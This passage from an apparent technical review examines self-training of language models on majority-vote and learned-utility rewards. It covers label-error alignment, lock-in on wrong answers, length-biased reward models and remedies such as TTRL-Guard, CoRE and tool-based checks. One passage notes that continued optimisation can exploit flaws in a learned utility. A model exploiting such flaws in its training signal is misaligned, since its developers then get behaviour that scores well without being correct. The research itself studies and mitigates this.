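The sum grows like √*B* when *ρ* is zero and eventually like *B* when *ρ* is positive. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 for true-label updates on problems with a correct majority, and close to zero for majority-voting errors.

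A larger batch greatly reduces the effect of independent label errors but only slightly reduces the effect of shared ones. Suppose 30% of the problems have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an error as large as a typical true update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 21% of the size of the true signal with 256 problems and about 4% with 10,000. If they are as aligned with one another as the true updates are, they add up to about 35% with 256 problems and 30% with 10,000.

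This result is compatible with the evidence of lock-in because the experiments differed in how many problems they trained on at once and how often they repeated them. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step in a short run. The extinction-window study used batches of eight and went through the same problems 30 or 60 times, so a wrong label had many more chances to affect the model's answers to that problem. Most of Hwang and colleagues' runs trained on a single question. When they trained on 64 questions together, the initial leader won 68% of the time instead of 83%.

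Sharing an update across problems does not always help the right answer. In those multiple-choice runs, it also changed how often each letter was selected, and a general bias toward one letter is unrelated to which answer is correct. Training on one problem is more likely to correct errors on another when both call for similar reasoning.

Majority-vote training improved the accuracy of single answers much more than the accuracy of the majority vote. On MATH-500, it raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from training on true labels. Accuracy under a vote of 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for true labels. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the majority answer more consistently. This helps on problems where the majority is right, which explains the large average gain, but not on hard problems where the most common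 answer is wrong.

### From votes to learned utilities

The errors in majority voting come almost entirely from the model's own mistakes, which Wilson and colleagues found to be mostly specific to each problem. A learned utility adds its own mistakes, which can be the same across problems, such as overrating long answers on every prompt in the batch.

Wilson and colleagues compared several rewards on the same responses. The last column below estimates the cosine between each reward's update and the true-label update in a very large batch. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

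| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Agreement with true labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

At the same error rate, random mistakes left the direction intact, but mistakes based on length nearly destroyed it. The reward model's score was high, at 0.982, but its 95% interval lay entirely below 1, and a larger batch would not close the gap. The test also used mathematics problems, where a preferred style competes less with correctness than in open-ended chat.

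The reward model scored responses without references, and some of its shortfall might disappear if it had them. Nobody has measured this for MBR utilities in the same way. Neither averaging over pseudo-references nor using a larger batch would remove a candidate-level error that recurs across prompts.

A learned utility also continues to provide a training signal after the model's answers agree. Many of these training methods subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. Once all the responses have the same final answer, every majority-vote reward equals the average, and the problem no longer affects training. A learned utility might still score those responses from 0.90 to 0.92 because their wording differs slightly. Some methods then divide by the group's standard deviation, which turns these small differences into full-sized training signals. Continued optimisation on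 them can reach flaws in the utility that ordinary samples never expose, such as BLEURT's high scores for the hotel review.

The theory of lock-in also transfers only partly. Under exact match, each vote for one answer is a vote lost to the others. A graded utility gives partial credit, so a compromise can win even if few other answers match it exactly, and similar answers can raise each other's scores. Training may then settle on a style or a vague answer instead of a single wrong answer. The same feedback could still occur, since the model would generate more texts like the winner and those would serve as the next references, but the normal-tail law doesn't describe that process.

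### Remedies and the information they add

Some remedies use only information already in the model's samples, and others add outside evidence. The rows in this table come from different models and tests, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared.

| Remedy | Added information | Test | Majority vote | With remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTRL-Guard | None | Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on four mathematics sets | 42.3% | 45.5% |
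| CoRE | The model's confidence and reasoning text | Average gain over untrained models | 20.4 points | 21.7 points |
| Code checks | A code interpreter | AIME 2024 mathematics competition | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Solver checks | A logic solver | Logic puzzles | 48.6% | 78.5% |
| True labels | The correct answers | Accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 | 77.2% | 84.5% |

TTRL-Guard, the remedy proposed in the extinction-window study, tracks how often the winning answer changes. It reduces rewards while the winner is unstable, gives a small reward to other popular answers, and later skips many updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant. This delays lock-in and gives the right answer more time to win, but it cannot distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. It also protects only answers with at least a quarter of the votes, so it would not protect the right answer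 in the earlier example, where 8 of 32 responses agreed on a wrong answer and 3 were right.

CoRE can select the correct answer even when a smaller minority of responses reach it. It groups responses by final answer and measures each group's coherence, meaning how similar the reasoning is within the group. If CoRE used coherence alone, 8 correct responses would need to be about 3.3 times as coherent as 24 wrong ones to win. But it also gives more weight to responses with higher token probabilities, and with the confidence gap that Mehrish observed, the correct responses can win even if they are slightly less coherent than the wrong ones. If the wrong responses are the more confident ones, the weighting makes it harder for the correct ones to win.

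*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCOPE, another confidence-based method, and reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC, two sets of competition problems. In the extinction-window study's comparison, SCOPE beat majority-vote training on average for Llama (29.6% against 24.1%) but not for Qwen2.5-7B (42.0% against 42.3%). A different paper with the same main title has the model reflect on and verify its own solutions. All these methods depend on the model having information that its votes don't reflect, which seems least likely when the model is confident in a misconception.

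External tools can supply evidence that the model lacks. In the tool-verification study, a second language model turns each solution into a short program, and an interpreter runs it. A response whose answer matches the program's result typically counts as five votes instead of one. In the example with 8 wrong votes and 3 right ones, the right answer would win by 15 to 8 if only the correct responses passed the check. If two of the wrong responses also passed, the wrong answer would win by 16 to 15.

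A weak checker can lower accuracy. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain majority voting. The small checker often copied the answer it was supposed to test and printed it as the program's result. Discarding every response that failed the check was also less reliable than giving extra votes to those that passed, because even the better checkers made many mistakes.

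The tool helped even without the second model's knowledge. When the model in training wrote its own checking programs, accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose for all three models tested. Llama improved from 13.3% to 16.9%, but the small mathematics model improved only from 15.8% to 16.7%, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The largest gain came on logic puzzles, where a solver can check the whole answer, which is close to having a true label. Most chat prompts have no comparable tool.

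Human labels would work, but they cost money, so a developer has to choose which questions to label. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open. Labels would then go to the questions where a small intervention could change the winner. This approach would miss questions on which the model is confidently wrong, because the forecast predicts which answer will win, not whether it is correct. Labelling a random sample of questions could show how common those cases are.

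Labels help most early in training, because they can reward a correct answer only if the model still produces one. If the correct answer has a probability of 5%, a batch of 32 samples contains it 81% of the time. If training has already reduced that probability to 0.1%, a batch contains it only 3% of the time, so most updates on that question have no correct answer to reinforce.
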